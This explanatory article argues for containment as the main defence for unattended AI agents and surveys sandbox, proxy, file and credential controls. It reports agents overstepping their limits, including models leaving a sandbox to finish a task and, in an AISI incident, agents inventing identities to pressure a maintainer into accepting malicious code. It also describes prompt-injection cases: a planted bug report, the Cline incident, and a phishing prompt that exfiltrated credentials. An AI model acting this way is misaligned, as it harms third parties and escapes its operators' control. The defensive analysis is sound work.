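# Containment as the main defence for AI agents that run unattended

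## Unattended runs and how untrusted content takes them over

Containment, in the security of AI agents, means using software or hardware outside the model to restrict what an agent can reach, which limits the damage it can do if it goes wrong. The idea is much older than language models. It is now debated for AI agents because companies let them work for hours with nobody watching, while the agents read web pages, files and messages that strangers may have written. There are two other kinds of defence. Monitoring means that a person or a program checks the agent's actions, either before they take effect or afterwards from the records. Model-level defences, such as training, instructions and filters, make the model less likely to misbehave. Developers often combine all three, and the disagreement is about which to rely on most when no person is there.

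### Agents, tool calls and runs

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model in a loop with a program that acts on its output. The model picks an action, the program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as more text, which the model uses to pick the next action. The model requests each action through a tool call, a short structured output that names a tool, such as a command line or a mail account, and specifies what to do with it. Only the program accesses files and networks directly, using whatever passwords and permissions the operator has supplied. A run is the whole sequence from when the agent receives its task until it stops.

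*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines agentic systems partly by how much less often a person checks on the agent than the agent acts. In an unattended run, nobody watches while the agent acts, though someone may review the results later. Some of these runs start on a timer. Others are part of build pipelines, the automated jobs that test and publish software, and start when something happens in the project, such as a member of the public reporting a bug. Developers also leave coding agents working overnight. A person running ten agents at once is not watching most of what they do, even if she sits at her desk all day.

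Estimates of how much agents run unattended vary widely. Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days* reports coding runs of 36 to 48 hours, citing an executive at the agency. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, so people are unlikely to have watched most of it live. But over half of the successful harder tasks, those that would take a person four to eight hours, needed at least one intervention. That may be changing quickly. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* relays newer OpenAI estimates that agents finished 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without intervention by October, up from 13% in March. All of these numbers come from firms with an interest in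 capable agents.

Spending records, however, suggest that agents are not working around the clock. If they were, Sunday would account for about one seventh (14%) of businesses' weekly AI use. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Kharazian (2026) used records from the payments company Ramp and found that Sunday's share fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of card purchases. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. The data are better evidence that employees start the runs than that they supervise them, since a run launched on a Tuesday morning and never checked again counts as weekday use. Sunday's share could also fall while the number of weekend runs rose, if weekday use grew faster.

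Some older figures are consistent with long runs being a small part of the total. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the median stretch of work before the agent stopped lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Experienced users let the agent act without any approvals in over 40% of their sessions, about twice the rate of newcomers, but they also interrupted it more often, so many of them were presumably still watching. These durations come only from interactive sessions, so they exclude scheduled jobs and pipelines.

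### A nightly agent and a stranger's bug report

Suppose the maintainers of a public code project run an agent every night. It reads new bug reports, tries to reproduce each bug by running the project's code, and writes a proposed fix for the maintainers to look at in the morning. To do this, it holds an access token, a string of characters that gives whoever presents it certain rights over the project, including the right to upload changes. It also has an internet connection to download the libraries the code depends on. The set-up is ordinary, but anyone can file a bug report, so the agent reads untrusted content, meaning text that someone other than its user or operator may have written.

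Now a stranger files a report with a plausible description of a crash. Further down, the stranger includes instructions for the agent to gather the credentials it can find and send them to an outside address. That night, the agent makes a tool call to fetch the new reports, and the program around it adds the result to the model's context, which is all the text the model receives at each step. The context now contains the maintainers' task and, a few paragraphs later, the stranger's instructions.

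Current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text, a weakness that Syed and colleagues regard as basic to them. A programmer can send a conventional database a command and its data separately, and the database will then never execute the data, whatever they contain. A language model has no such separation. Developers mark which text comes from the operator and which from a tool, and they train models to give the operator's text more weight, but this only gives the model a tendency, which no software enforces.

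Bug reports make the problem even harder because a good report contains instructions (run this command, open that file, observe the error) that the agent has to follow to do its job. The agent must judge which steps are needed to reproduce the bug, and a careful attacker will word the harmful step to look like one of them.

Many attempts fail at this point. When one succeeds, the model issues a tool call that sends the credentials out, and the surrounding program runs it like any other call. This is a prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in an agent's input so that the agent follows them instead of doing what its user intended. It is indirect because the instructions arrived in untrusted content. The agent is now compromised, meaning its actions no longer serve its user's purpose. An error or the model's own misbehaviour can also compromise an agent, without any attacker.

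The agent may then fix the bug, and in the morning the maintainers find a sensible proposal. The records may not alert them either. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that the log after such an attack shows only a successful, authorised call. Vetting the tools beforehand doesn't help much, because a connector that passes every check for malicious code can still fetch a file that a stranger wrote.

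An injection can also outlast the run in which it arrives if the agent keeps notes for later runs, because instructions that get into the notes come back every time it starts. Anthropic expects this problem to grow as agents carry more material between sessions, and it sees a related danger when several agents divide the work. For example, one agent might read the bug reports and pass a summary to another. This can protect the second agent from hostile text if the summary contains only plain facts. But if the designers have the second agent trust the summary more than a raw report because it came from inside the system, an injection that survives the summarising gains authority.

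Greshake and colleagues published early demonstrations of indirect injection in 2023, against several applications already in use. Since then, the targets have changed more than the mechanism. An assistant that summarises a poisoned web page may give its user a false answer, which the user has some chance of catching. The nightly agent can act on what it reads while its user is asleep.

### The confused deputy

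Security engineers call this kind of failure a "confused deputy", after Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy's deputy was a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, on a commercial system that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write in a protected directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them gave it the name of the billing file. That user wasn't allowed to write to that file, but the compiler was, and it overwrote the records.

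The compiler had authority from both the company and the customer, and it used the company's authority to carry out the customer's request. This required no break-in, because the operating system checked only whether the compiler was allowed to write there, and it was.

The nightly agent is in the same position. Its token comes from the maintainers and the request comes from the stranger, but the code-hosting service can check only that the token is valid, so the stranger can use the token without stealing it. A smarter agent therefore helps only up to a point. A person with the same standing permissions, handling the same anonymous messages, would also sometimes make mistakes, and each mistake would carry the employer's full authority.

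The comparison with the compiler doesn't fully extend to Hardy's remedy, which was to have the requester hand over the right to a file together with its name, so that the compiler would never use its own rights by accident. That works when each request arrives separately and from a known sender. A model's context mixes the maintainers' task, the stranger's report and the output of earlier tool calls, and no one can say with confidence which sentence led to a given action. The confusion is therefore harder to remove from a language model than from a compiler, so it matters more how much authority the agent has to begin with.

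The most damage a compromised agent could do with the access it has is usually called its blast radius. For the nightly agent, this includes every change the token permits and every file on the machine, which the agent could send anywhere on the internet. Anthropic divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the blast radius. It reports that better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the blast radius keeps growing as agents become more capable and operators give them more access.

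### The Cline case

In December 2025 the maintainers of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool, set up an agent similar to the nightly one. Whenever anyone opened an issue (a bug report or a request) on the project's page at GitHub, the code-hosting site, a pipeline job started Anthropic's Claude model to analyse the issue and respond to it. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) is the company's account of what followed. *Clinejection*, published under the name adnanthekhan, is the account by Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw.

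The agent's formal permissions were limited. It could read the project's code but not change it, it could write to issues, and it worked in a temporary environment. By Khan's reading, the only secret it directly exposed was the key that paid for its own use of the model. But it also had a shell, or command line, and anyone with a GitHub account could give it text to read. Rizwan later judged this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". When Khan tried an injection in a copy of the project, it worked on every attempt.

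The boundary that failed was between the issue-reading job and the nightly job that published test versions of Cline. The two jobs shared the cache of stored files that GitHub keeps for each project, so code that ran in the first could tamper with what the second would load. The second job held credentials for publishing to three public software registries, which accepted them for full releases as well as test versions. The Hacker News (2026), a trade publication, blamed a misconfiguration that gave the agent excessive permissions. That is a fair criticism of the agent's command-line access, but the release credentials were not among its permissions. Because the shared cache exposed them, a hijacked agent could do much more damage than its permissions suggested.

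Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and followed up several times. Cline did not act until he published his findings on 9 February. It then removed the job within half an hour and began replacing its credentials, but staff deleted the wrong token for npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one working. Khan passed on an anonymous message from someone who claimed to hold valid credentials, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all. On 17 February an unknown party used the surviving token to publish a new version of Cline's command-line program. It stayed up for about eight hours, and anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source project they had not asked for.

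Cline lost a publishing token and, for eight hours, control over what some of its users installed. According to Rizwan, the program was identical to the previous release, nobody took any user data, and a check of every release since December found no other unauthorised version. This is the company's own assessment. The token probably leaked through the agent, but this is not proven. Khan found signs in the release job's records that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, before he went public. He calls the issue-reading agent the most obvious way in but cannot tell whether the intruder used it. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have used this route but does not show the injection itself.

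The system's design limited some of the damage. The agent's job had no permission to upload code, and the project's source stayed clean. The version of Cline for JetBrains editors had its own credentials in a separate repository, which the attack could not reach. Cline had also replaced the tokens for the other two registries before anyone misused them. The damage was otherwise limited only because the intruder did not use the same installation step to run malicious software on every one of those machines, which was possible.

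## The case for containment first

An operator cannot know which bug report will carry an attack, or whether the attack will work on her agent. People who put containment first conclude that she should decide what the agent may access as if an attacker already controlled it, and only then work on making a takeover less likely. Security engineers call this assuming compromise, or assuming breach.

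### Assuming compromise

Containment is older than AI agents. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos recalls that about a decade ago defenders stopped trying to keep all malicious software from running. They assumed some would get in, so they divided their networks into segments and gave each account only the access it needed. He wants companies to treat language models the same way, with controls that operate outside the model. Sophos sells some of those controls, but McKerchar concedes that the best-known attacks on agents are still mostly research demonstrations.

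In May 2026, Anthropic's engineers recommended containing an agent through its environment first, then steering its behaviour through the model. The environment here means sandboxes, virtual machines and rules on files and network traffic. Model-level defences will sometimes fail, and limits outside the model remain in place when they do. Tight limits also allow agents to run with less supervision. For example, Anthropic provides a ready-made container for Claude Code so that it can run unattended.

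Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), from Imperial College London and Microsoft, take a harder line in *Airlock*. They argue that model-level defences reduce the risk but offer no deterministic guarantee, meaning a rule that gives the same answer to the same request whatever state the model is in. "We must therefore treat the agent as potentially malicious", they write. They assume that an adversary may control the agent from the outset or take it over through its inputs, its tools or the model's own behaviour. They also assume that the adversary has already escaped the sandbox and controls the surrounding operating system, so the design does not depend on how the agent went wrong.

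David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes a similar argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable" deputy and concludes that designers should concentrate on constraining what the system can do. He recommends a rule from an online exchange between two developers: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the nightly agent would have only a stranger's rights while it read a stranger's bug report. It could read the public code and post a comment, but it would have no token for uploading changes, so something else would have to upload the fix.

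OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to her and some of the lies will work, so the payment system caps what she can give away. OpenAI wants agents built so that a successful manipulation has a limited effect. However, it does not rank containment above training, and it reports that most of the attacks on ChatGPT that it knows about fail because the model refuses.

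Government advice also does not rank containment against other defences. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, tells organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency. But it also calls human oversight and rigorous monitoring essential, and advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Anthropic, which sells agents, argues that the benefits lost by not deploying them have grown large enough to favour adoption, provided that developers can make the products safe. By the time of its May article, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

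### An attacker, a user or the model itself

Anthropic sorts the causes of harm into outside attackers, users who misuse the agent through malice or carelessness, and models that do something harmful nobody asked for. A defence that relies on recognising bad behaviour has a different problem to solve in each case.

Outside attackers are hard to defend against because they can put hostile text in many places. For an agent that operates a browser, OpenAI lists emails, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and arbitrary web pages. The text can also look ordinary. OpenAI describes a 2025 attack, disguised as routine correspondence about staff restructuring, that worked half the time in testing. It says that filters that classify incoming text usually miss such attacks because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

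An attack is harder for an agent to recognise when the instructions come from a deceived user. In February 2026, in a controlled internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee an email that looked like a colleague asking for a small favour, with a prompt ready to paste into Claude Code. The employee ran the prompt. Most of it read like routine task instructions, but one step had the agent read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Anthropic then ran the same prompt 25 times, and Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of those runs.

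The model-level defences judge an action largely by whether the user wants it. Here the user had typed the instruction, so the defences had nothing anomalous to catch. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. Its engineers concluded that only the environment could have stopped the leak, either by blocking the outgoing request or by using a file boundary to keep the credentials out of the agent's reach. Because the exercise repeated one prompt, the result of 24 out of 25 shows that a successful prompt can keep working almost every time, but it is weak evidence of how often deceived users in general would cause a leak.

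The user may also be the attacker. The agencies describe a hypothetical insider who asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even though the request came from outside the privileged IT group.

A model can also do harm without an attacker or a harmful request. Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to finish a task, and it warns that more capable models make fewer plain errors but are better at finding ways around restrictions nobody thought to write down. *Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a case in more detail. It covers 122 runs in July 2026, in which agents built on seven models worked on a hacking exercise in a simulated network. AISI had given the agents open internet access so they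 could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unrequested actions against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but judged that in several cases it was only narrowly avoided, because people were vigilant.

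The share of 10 in 122 is not an estimate for ordinary use, because the filters were off and some prompts wrongly led the agents to believe they could not solve the exercise within its rules. However, agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. AISI cannot say when the agents understood that they were acting on the real world. The ten runs were not ten separate failures, because most of the 19 actions arose from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

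The boundary between the agents and AISI's other systems held, and no agent tried to break through it, but the internet connection had no comparable limit. A rule that let agents download files but not post anything would have blocked the fake accounts and the proposed code change, whatever the agent's reason for attempting them. A list of approved sites might not have been enough, since GitHub hosts both useful tools and the project the agent tried to alter. AISI concluded that containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

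The nightly agent shows how one limit can protect against all of these causes. Suppose its token stays outside the sandbox and its network connection reaches only the registry that supplies code libraries. A stranger may file a report asking for the token, a maintainer may paste in a prompt that asks for it, or the agent may decide by itself that it needs more access to fix the bug. In every case, the sandbox contains no token for the agent to send. A classifier would have to recognise hostile text in the first case, a harmful request from a legitimate user in the second, and a bad plan with no hostile text behind it in the third.

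The causes can also overlap. After the phishing exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt on internal Slack, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The prompt had first reached an agent through a deceived user, but now other agents could come across it in what they read. The staff added a marker string so that they would notice if an agent picked it up. A limit on what an agent can access could stay the same whichever way the prompt arrived.

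A single limit covers careless or deceived users only if they cannot lift it as part of the same mistake. If the phishing email could also have persuaded the employee to turn off the sandbox, the sandbox would only have added a step to the deception. Anthropic therefore recommends that Claude Cowork, its agent for people who are not programmers, have an always-on boundary that administrators set.

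### Probability times damage

Anthropic's split of risk into likelihood and blast radius can be written as a formula:

expected loss = probability of a compromise × damage per compromise

Suppose the nightly agent has a 0.1% chance of being compromised on any one night, independently of other nights. This number and the sums of money below are invented. The chance of getting through 365 nights without a compromise is 0.999^365, or about 69%, so the chance of at least one compromise in the year is about 31%.

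Suppose a compromise costs $500,000, and the maintainers can either make the agent ten times harder to compromise or restrict its access so that a compromise costs a tenth as much.

| | Chance per night | Damage per compromise | Expected loss per year | Chance of at least one compromise in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.1% | $500,000 | $182,500 | 31% |
| Harder to compromise | 0.01% | $500,000 | $18,250 | 3.6% |
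| Less access | 0.1% | $50,000 | $18,250 | 31% |

Both measures cut the expected loss by the same amount, so the formula gives no reason to begin with containment. The table may even favour the harder-to-compromise agent, since its maintainers would have far fewer incidents to investigate and explain. The maintainers could also do both, which would reduce the expected loss to $1,825. The case for containment first needs further premises about how compromises happen and what people can bear to lose.

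### Premises that favour containment

One premise is that the worst case matters more than the average. Suppose the maintainers would go out of business if they lost $200,000 in a year. With the harder-to-compromise agent, a single compromise would ruin them, and the chance of one is 3.6% a year. With the restricted agent, it would take at least four compromises in the same year, which has a chance of about 0.05%. That is a strong reason to prefer the cap, provided the $50,000 limit actually holds. Someone who could easily absorb a $500,000 loss would have less reason to care which measure she chose.

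An attacker who can file any number of bug reports can also keep trying, whereas the example assumes that attacks occur at a fixed rate. A thousand independent attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, would give the attacker about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and the wording can be improved between attempts. David C expects attackers to refine their attempts this way. In Anthropic's benchmark results for one model, the success rate rises from about 0.1% on a single attempt to 5–6% after 100 adaptive ones. A firm rule, by contrast, blocks a forbidden request however many times the attacker tries.

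An attacker can probe a containment rule as well as the model, and any flaw he finds in the rule will probably work every time. Retrying therefore favours containment only where the boundary is harder to get through than the model. Containment can also help the defender notice attacks. David C suggests watching for failed tool calls, because they may reveal an attack early, and tight limits block calls that would have succeeded for an unrestricted agent.

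Failures of the same model also tend to happen together. Anthropic's phishing prompt worked in nearly every run, as did the injection that Adnan Khan tried on his copy of the Cline project. An average failure rate of 0.1% may therefore come from a few texts that almost always work and many that never do. Suppose a thousand projects use the same agent. If their failures are independent, about one project is compromised on a typical night. If they all share one flaw that an attacker finds on one night in a thousand, he can take over all of them that night. Both cases average one project per night, but the second is much worse for anyone who relies on many of those projects at once.

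Limits on each project's agent would reduce the total damage on such a night. They would be less reliable if every project used the same sandbox software, because one flaw could open every sandbox at once. The premise therefore favours defences that fail for different reasons. A boundary outside the model is usually such a defence, because text that misleads the model does not by itself change a firewall rule.

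Unattended agents also have nobody to interrupt them. Damage often grows until somebody stops it, and a person watching can sometimes stop it early. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* quotes Zack Korman, head of the AI security firm Embroidery, who thinks an agent is unlikely to do serious harm in the background while its user is chatting with it. He says the risk rises dramatically when the user gives it a long task with a difficult goal and walks away. AISI's agents took their unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July. The first security alert came only on 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of it.

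A limit set before the run works while everyone is asleep. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that agents can move faster than people can monitor them, so even a person who stays awake may act too late. These are reasons not to rely on a human monitor, but they apply much less to a program that checks every action before it takes effect, because such a program also runs all night.

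Another practical argument for containment is that an operator can estimate the damage from a compromise more directly than its probability. To estimate the probability, she has to guess at attackers she has never met and at the weaknesses of a model she did not build. She can estimate the damage by listing the files, credentials and outside addresses the agent can reach. The list can be incomplete, as the shared cache at Cline showed, but she can find a forgotten connection by inspecting her own systems. She has no similar way to count the untried sentences that could mislead the model.

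None of these premises accounts for the drawbacks of each measure. McKerchar has seen pilot projects fail because their owners restricted the agents until they were useless. If switching to a newer model makes the nightly agent ten times harder to compromise and has no drawbacks, while restricting its network access stops it from reproducing half the bugs, the maintainers should switch models first. Starting with containment is sensible for people who don't yet know the drawbacks of each measure.

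### Threats the argument does not cover

Containment enforces whatever policy the operator chooses, including a bad one. Abdollahi and colleagues say they trust the user to select the right policy. The agencies describe a hypothetical company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when the agent first goes live. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments, while the logs look legitimate. A perfect sandbox would not prevent this, because the agent does nothing the company has forbidden.

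Companies may also forget what access they have granted. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports that Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days but still had their credentials and connections. Someone outside the organisation could have started about a quarter of these dormant agents with an unauthenticated web request. Arrakis is a security vendor, and its customers may not be typical. Some of the agents also run only monthly or quarterly, so an agent that has not run in 60 days has not necessarily been abandoned. But an unused agent with working credentials adds to the possible damage while doing no useful work.

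An operator can also be wrong about whether a limit exists. Anthropic has reported four incidents, separate from AISI's, in which an evaluation partner's set-up mistakenly connected Claude to the open internet. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. The argument for containment applies only to limits that somebody has put in place and checked.

A compromised agent can still do harm inside its limits. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude the misuse of authorised services from their guarantees, and McKerchar points out that a sandboxed agent with secrets and an internet connection can still leak the secrets. The agent can also damage the files it is supposed to work on. Its output can cause harm after the run has ended. For example, the nightly agent might propose a fix with a hidden weakness, and a maintainer, whom no sandbox restrains, might accept it the next morning.

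An operator who sets the limit may also count only her own losses. AISI's sandbox separated the agents from its other systems, but the people who received the deceptive messages were outside it and had no say in how much internet access the agents got. The blast radius should include their possible losses as well as the operator's.

For some tasks, any limit strict enough to make the worst case tolerable also makes the agent useless. David C writes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. Anthropic made a similar decision about a whole model in April 2026, when it judged the blast radius of Claude Mythos Preview too high for release. The company expects that it will be appropriate to release models with similar abilities more widely once defenders have strengthened critical systems and safeguards have matured.

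## How a contained run is built

In a contained run, the nightly agent has only the access its job needs. Each limit combines a rule, such as "write only inside this folder", with something outside the model that enforces it.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

The main ideas are about fifty years old. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed design principles for shared computers. Under least privilege, every program and user should have only the rights the job requires. Under complete mediation, the system should check every access to every object. They also advised designers to refuse access unless a rule grants it, which is how an allowlist works.

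A contained run needs both principles. Suppose the maintainers follow least privilege and give the nightly agent a token that can propose changes but cannot accept them. If the agent also has a command line on a machine where a maintainer has saved her password, it can use that password instead of the token, because nothing checks that route.

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) apply these principles by treating the model as an untrusted user. The program around the model acts as the kernel, the part of an operating system that controls access to files, memory and devices. A kernel is supposed to protect the machine whatever its users type, and Pirch and colleagues want the program around the model to do the same whatever the model requests.

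Pirch and colleagues examined OpenClaw and three similar assistants, which people run on their own machines and extend with add-ons. All four handled incoming text and checked file access at the same level of privilege, so no more privileged layer could block a hijacked agent from the files. Pirch and colleagues propose giving each add-on its own permissions, since one that fetches weather forecasts, for example, has no need to read private email. They also point out that a sandbox doesn't protect completely if an add-on can reach an unrestricted command line or an unfiltered connection.

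### Files

The operator decides whether the agent can read each folder, write to it, or do neither. Claude Cowork offers three modes for the folders a user shares: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deleting. The last mode protects against accidental deletion. But an agent that can write to a file can usually still overwrite it, so the user also needs a copy somewhere else.

Symbolic links make these rules harder to enforce. A symbolic link is a file that points to another location on the disk, and the operating system follows it automatically. Suppose the nightly agent may read only the project folder, but that folder contains a link called "notes" that points to a maintainer's private keys. If the sandbox checks the path before following the link, it approves the request because the path is inside the project, and the operating system then opens the keys. Anthropic therefore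 recommends following every link to its real location before checking whether the agent may access it.

Some files inside a permitted folder also need protection because other programs act on them later. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can edit most of a project but cannot write to the .git and .codex folders. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that .git can hold scripts that the version-control program runs automatically, and that .codex holds Codex's own settings. A compromised agent that could change these files might get its commands run outside the sandbox or loosen its own limits.

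An operator can also hide particular files within a folder. OpenAI's *Permissions* gives the example of blocking every file whose name ends in .env, where developers often keep passwords and keys, while leaving the rest of the project writable. In Codex, a rule for a narrower path overrides a rule for a broader one, so an operator can reopen one folder inside a blocked area. If two rules name the same path, the one that denies access applies.

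### Network access

Most of these designs send the agent's traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on the agent's behalf. The proxy checks each requested destination against an allowlist and refuses the connection if the destination isn't listed.

This works only if the sandbox has no other way out. OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, switches off the network inside a Docker container and leaves only a private connection to the proxy. When it uses a virtual machine, the machine has no network device. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, a program cannot bypass the proxy by ignoring the settings that direct traffic to it.

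A simple allowlist contains only domain names. OpenShell also checks which program is making the request, so the operator can let the package installer reach the library registry and refuse everything else. A stricter proxy also inspects the request itself. A GET request normally retrieves data, and a POST request normally submits it. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting for the cloud version of Codex that permits GET and two other methods, and blocks the methods for uploading, changing and deleting data. With this setting, the nightly agent could download a library but could not post a file to a stranger's server. It could still send out a little data by including it in the address it requests.

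The proxy has to decrypt requests to inspect them. OpenShell does this by default, using a temporary certificate that programs in the sandbox trust. Claude Code's built-in proxy does not, and instead allows or blocks requests based on the domain name that the program supplies. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* advises users who need inspection to install their own proxy.

When an operator adds rules about which requests are acceptable, OpenShell's proxy by default logs violations but still forwards the requests, which she could easily miss. NVIDIA recommends starting this way to find out whether the rules fit the agent's work, then switching to blocking. She should make the switch before an unattended run, since nobody will be reading the log.

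The proxy should also block connections to most internal addresses. Cloud servers often supply credentials at a special internal address, and company databases usually have private addresses. OpenShell always blocks the range that contains the credentials address, and Codex blocks private addresses by default when its proxy is on.

*Running Codex safely* describes how OpenAI applies similar rules to its own staff, with a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks known unwanted ones and asks for approval for unfamiliar domains. An unattended run has nobody to give approval, so the policy would have to block unfamiliar domains too.

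### Why file and network limits need each other

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox needs to limit both file access and network access. If an agent can read private keys and connect anywhere, it can send the keys out, even if it cannot change any files. If it can write anywhere but has no network access, it may be able to alter a system file so that another program that has access makes the connection for it.

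By default, Codex and Claude Code rely on the network limit to keep files the agent can read from leaving the user's machine. Codex can read most of the disk when it runs there, because compilers and other tools keep files in many places, and OpenAI acknowledges that the readable files may include keys. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read the user's cloud credentials unless the user blocks the folder that holds them.

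Allowing an agent to contact one new domain changes the risk to every file it can read. If an operator allows a public file-sharing site, she also needs to check which private files the agent could upload there. If she adds a writable folder, she needs to check which programs with network access may later run something from it.

### Credentials outside the sandbox

An agent often needs to use a service that requires a password or key, but it does not need to hold the real one. In OpenShell, the agent's programs use a meaningless string as a placeholder. The proxy checks the destination of each request and replaces the placeholder with the real key. If the agent sends the placeholder to an attacker, the attacker gets a string that works only through the proxy.

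Anthropic says its cloud version of Claude Code also keeps the real GitHub token outside the sandbox. The sandbox contains a limited credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. The proxy checks that the agent is uploading to the permitted repository and branch, then attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub.

Codex in the cloud instead divides the run into two phases. In the first, setup scripts can use secrets and the internet to install what the project needs. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the system then removes the secrets and, by default, disconnects the internet before the agent starts. This works for a secret needed only to download private libraries, but not if the agent needs to query a private database halfway through its task.

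These methods stop a compromised agent from stealing a key and using it somewhere else, but the agent can still use the key through the proxy. If the proxy attaches a token to every request to the code-hosting service, the agent can still delete a branch, so the proxy also needs rules about which requests get the token. This is another instance of the confused deputy problem, with the proxy in the role of the compiler.

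Keys can also reach the agent by accident. Programs often receive them through environment variables, settings that one program passes to the programs it starts. Commands in Claude Code's local sandbox inherit these variables by default, although an option removes Anthropic's and cloud providers' credentials.

### From operating-system rules to virtual machines

A hostile program must not be able to switch off enforcement of the file and network rules. An ordinary program opens a file or a connection through a system call, which is a request to the kernel, so the kernel can check each request before acting on it.

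On a Mac, Seatbelt limits a program, and everything it starts, to a list of permitted operations. Linux has several tools that work together. Bubblewrap gives a program a restricted view of the machine, hiding any folders the operator left out. Landlock limits which paths a program can read or write. Seccomp blocks chosen system calls, and OpenShell uses it to block those that could help a program escape the sandbox or look into another program's memory.

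These tools start quickly and let the agent use software already on the machine. OpenAI chose them for local Codex because developers often customise their laptops in ways that are hard to reproduce elsewhere. But the agent's commands still share a kernel with the rest of the machine, as they would in an ordinary container, and a flaw in that kernel could let a program escape.

gVisor reduces this exposure by putting a second kernel, which runs as a normal program, between the agent's code and the real one. The second kernel handles most system calls itself, so hostile code has fewer ways to reach the real kernel. Anthropic uses gVisor when Claude runs code in its chat product, claude.ai.

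A virtual machine has its own kernel and simulated hardware. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, separates it from the host computer. An attacker who gains full control inside the virtual machine still has to get through the hypervisor. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends that agent developers use isolated computing, such as virtual machines, with separate environments for users who must not share data.

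Isolation also has to protect the program that enforces the rules. If that program runs in the same virtual machine as the agent, an agent that takes over the machine can change the rules and the logs. OpenShell puts its supervisor, which makes the decisions, in a separate container or other environment. Abdollahi and colleagues go further with Airlock, a research prototype that runs the agent and the supervisor in two virtual machines that the processor protects from each other and from the host. They tested it on a development board.

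A strong boundary is of little use if the agent can too easily get permission to leave it. When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, the model can request to rerun it outside, which the user must approve. An administrator can turn this option off, and should do so for an unattended run, where an approval rule written for convenience might let the command through.

### Limits on time, spending and leftovers

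Some actions are acceptable once but harmful if repeated a thousand times. In October 2026 AWS, Amazon's cloud business, released a preview of a sandbox that can limit how often an agent acts or how much it spends. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes an agent that may post to a chat channel three times in ten minutes. The sandbox refuses a fourth attempt and identifies the rule, so the agent can wait. Another rule could limit payments through a particular service to $100 a day.

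Strands Box keeps a single history of the actions it checks, so its rules can also depend on what happened earlier. For example, a rule might let an agent upload code only after the tests pass. Files that the operator shares with the agent directly do not appear in this history, so the operator must route a file through the checked tools for such a rule to cover it. AWS engineer Marc Brooker acknowledges that the rules can look hard to write. He also acknowledges that checking more kinds of action requires more code, and that bugs in that code could let an agent bypass the policy.

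A pipeline can stop a job after a set time, such as two hours, and agent programs commonly stop after a fixed number of steps. A limit on memory and processor use keeps one run from slowing everything else on the machine. The operator should set these limits outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot extend them. They work best against harm that builds up gradually, such as a large bill, but a two-hour limit won't prevent a password from leaking in the first minute.

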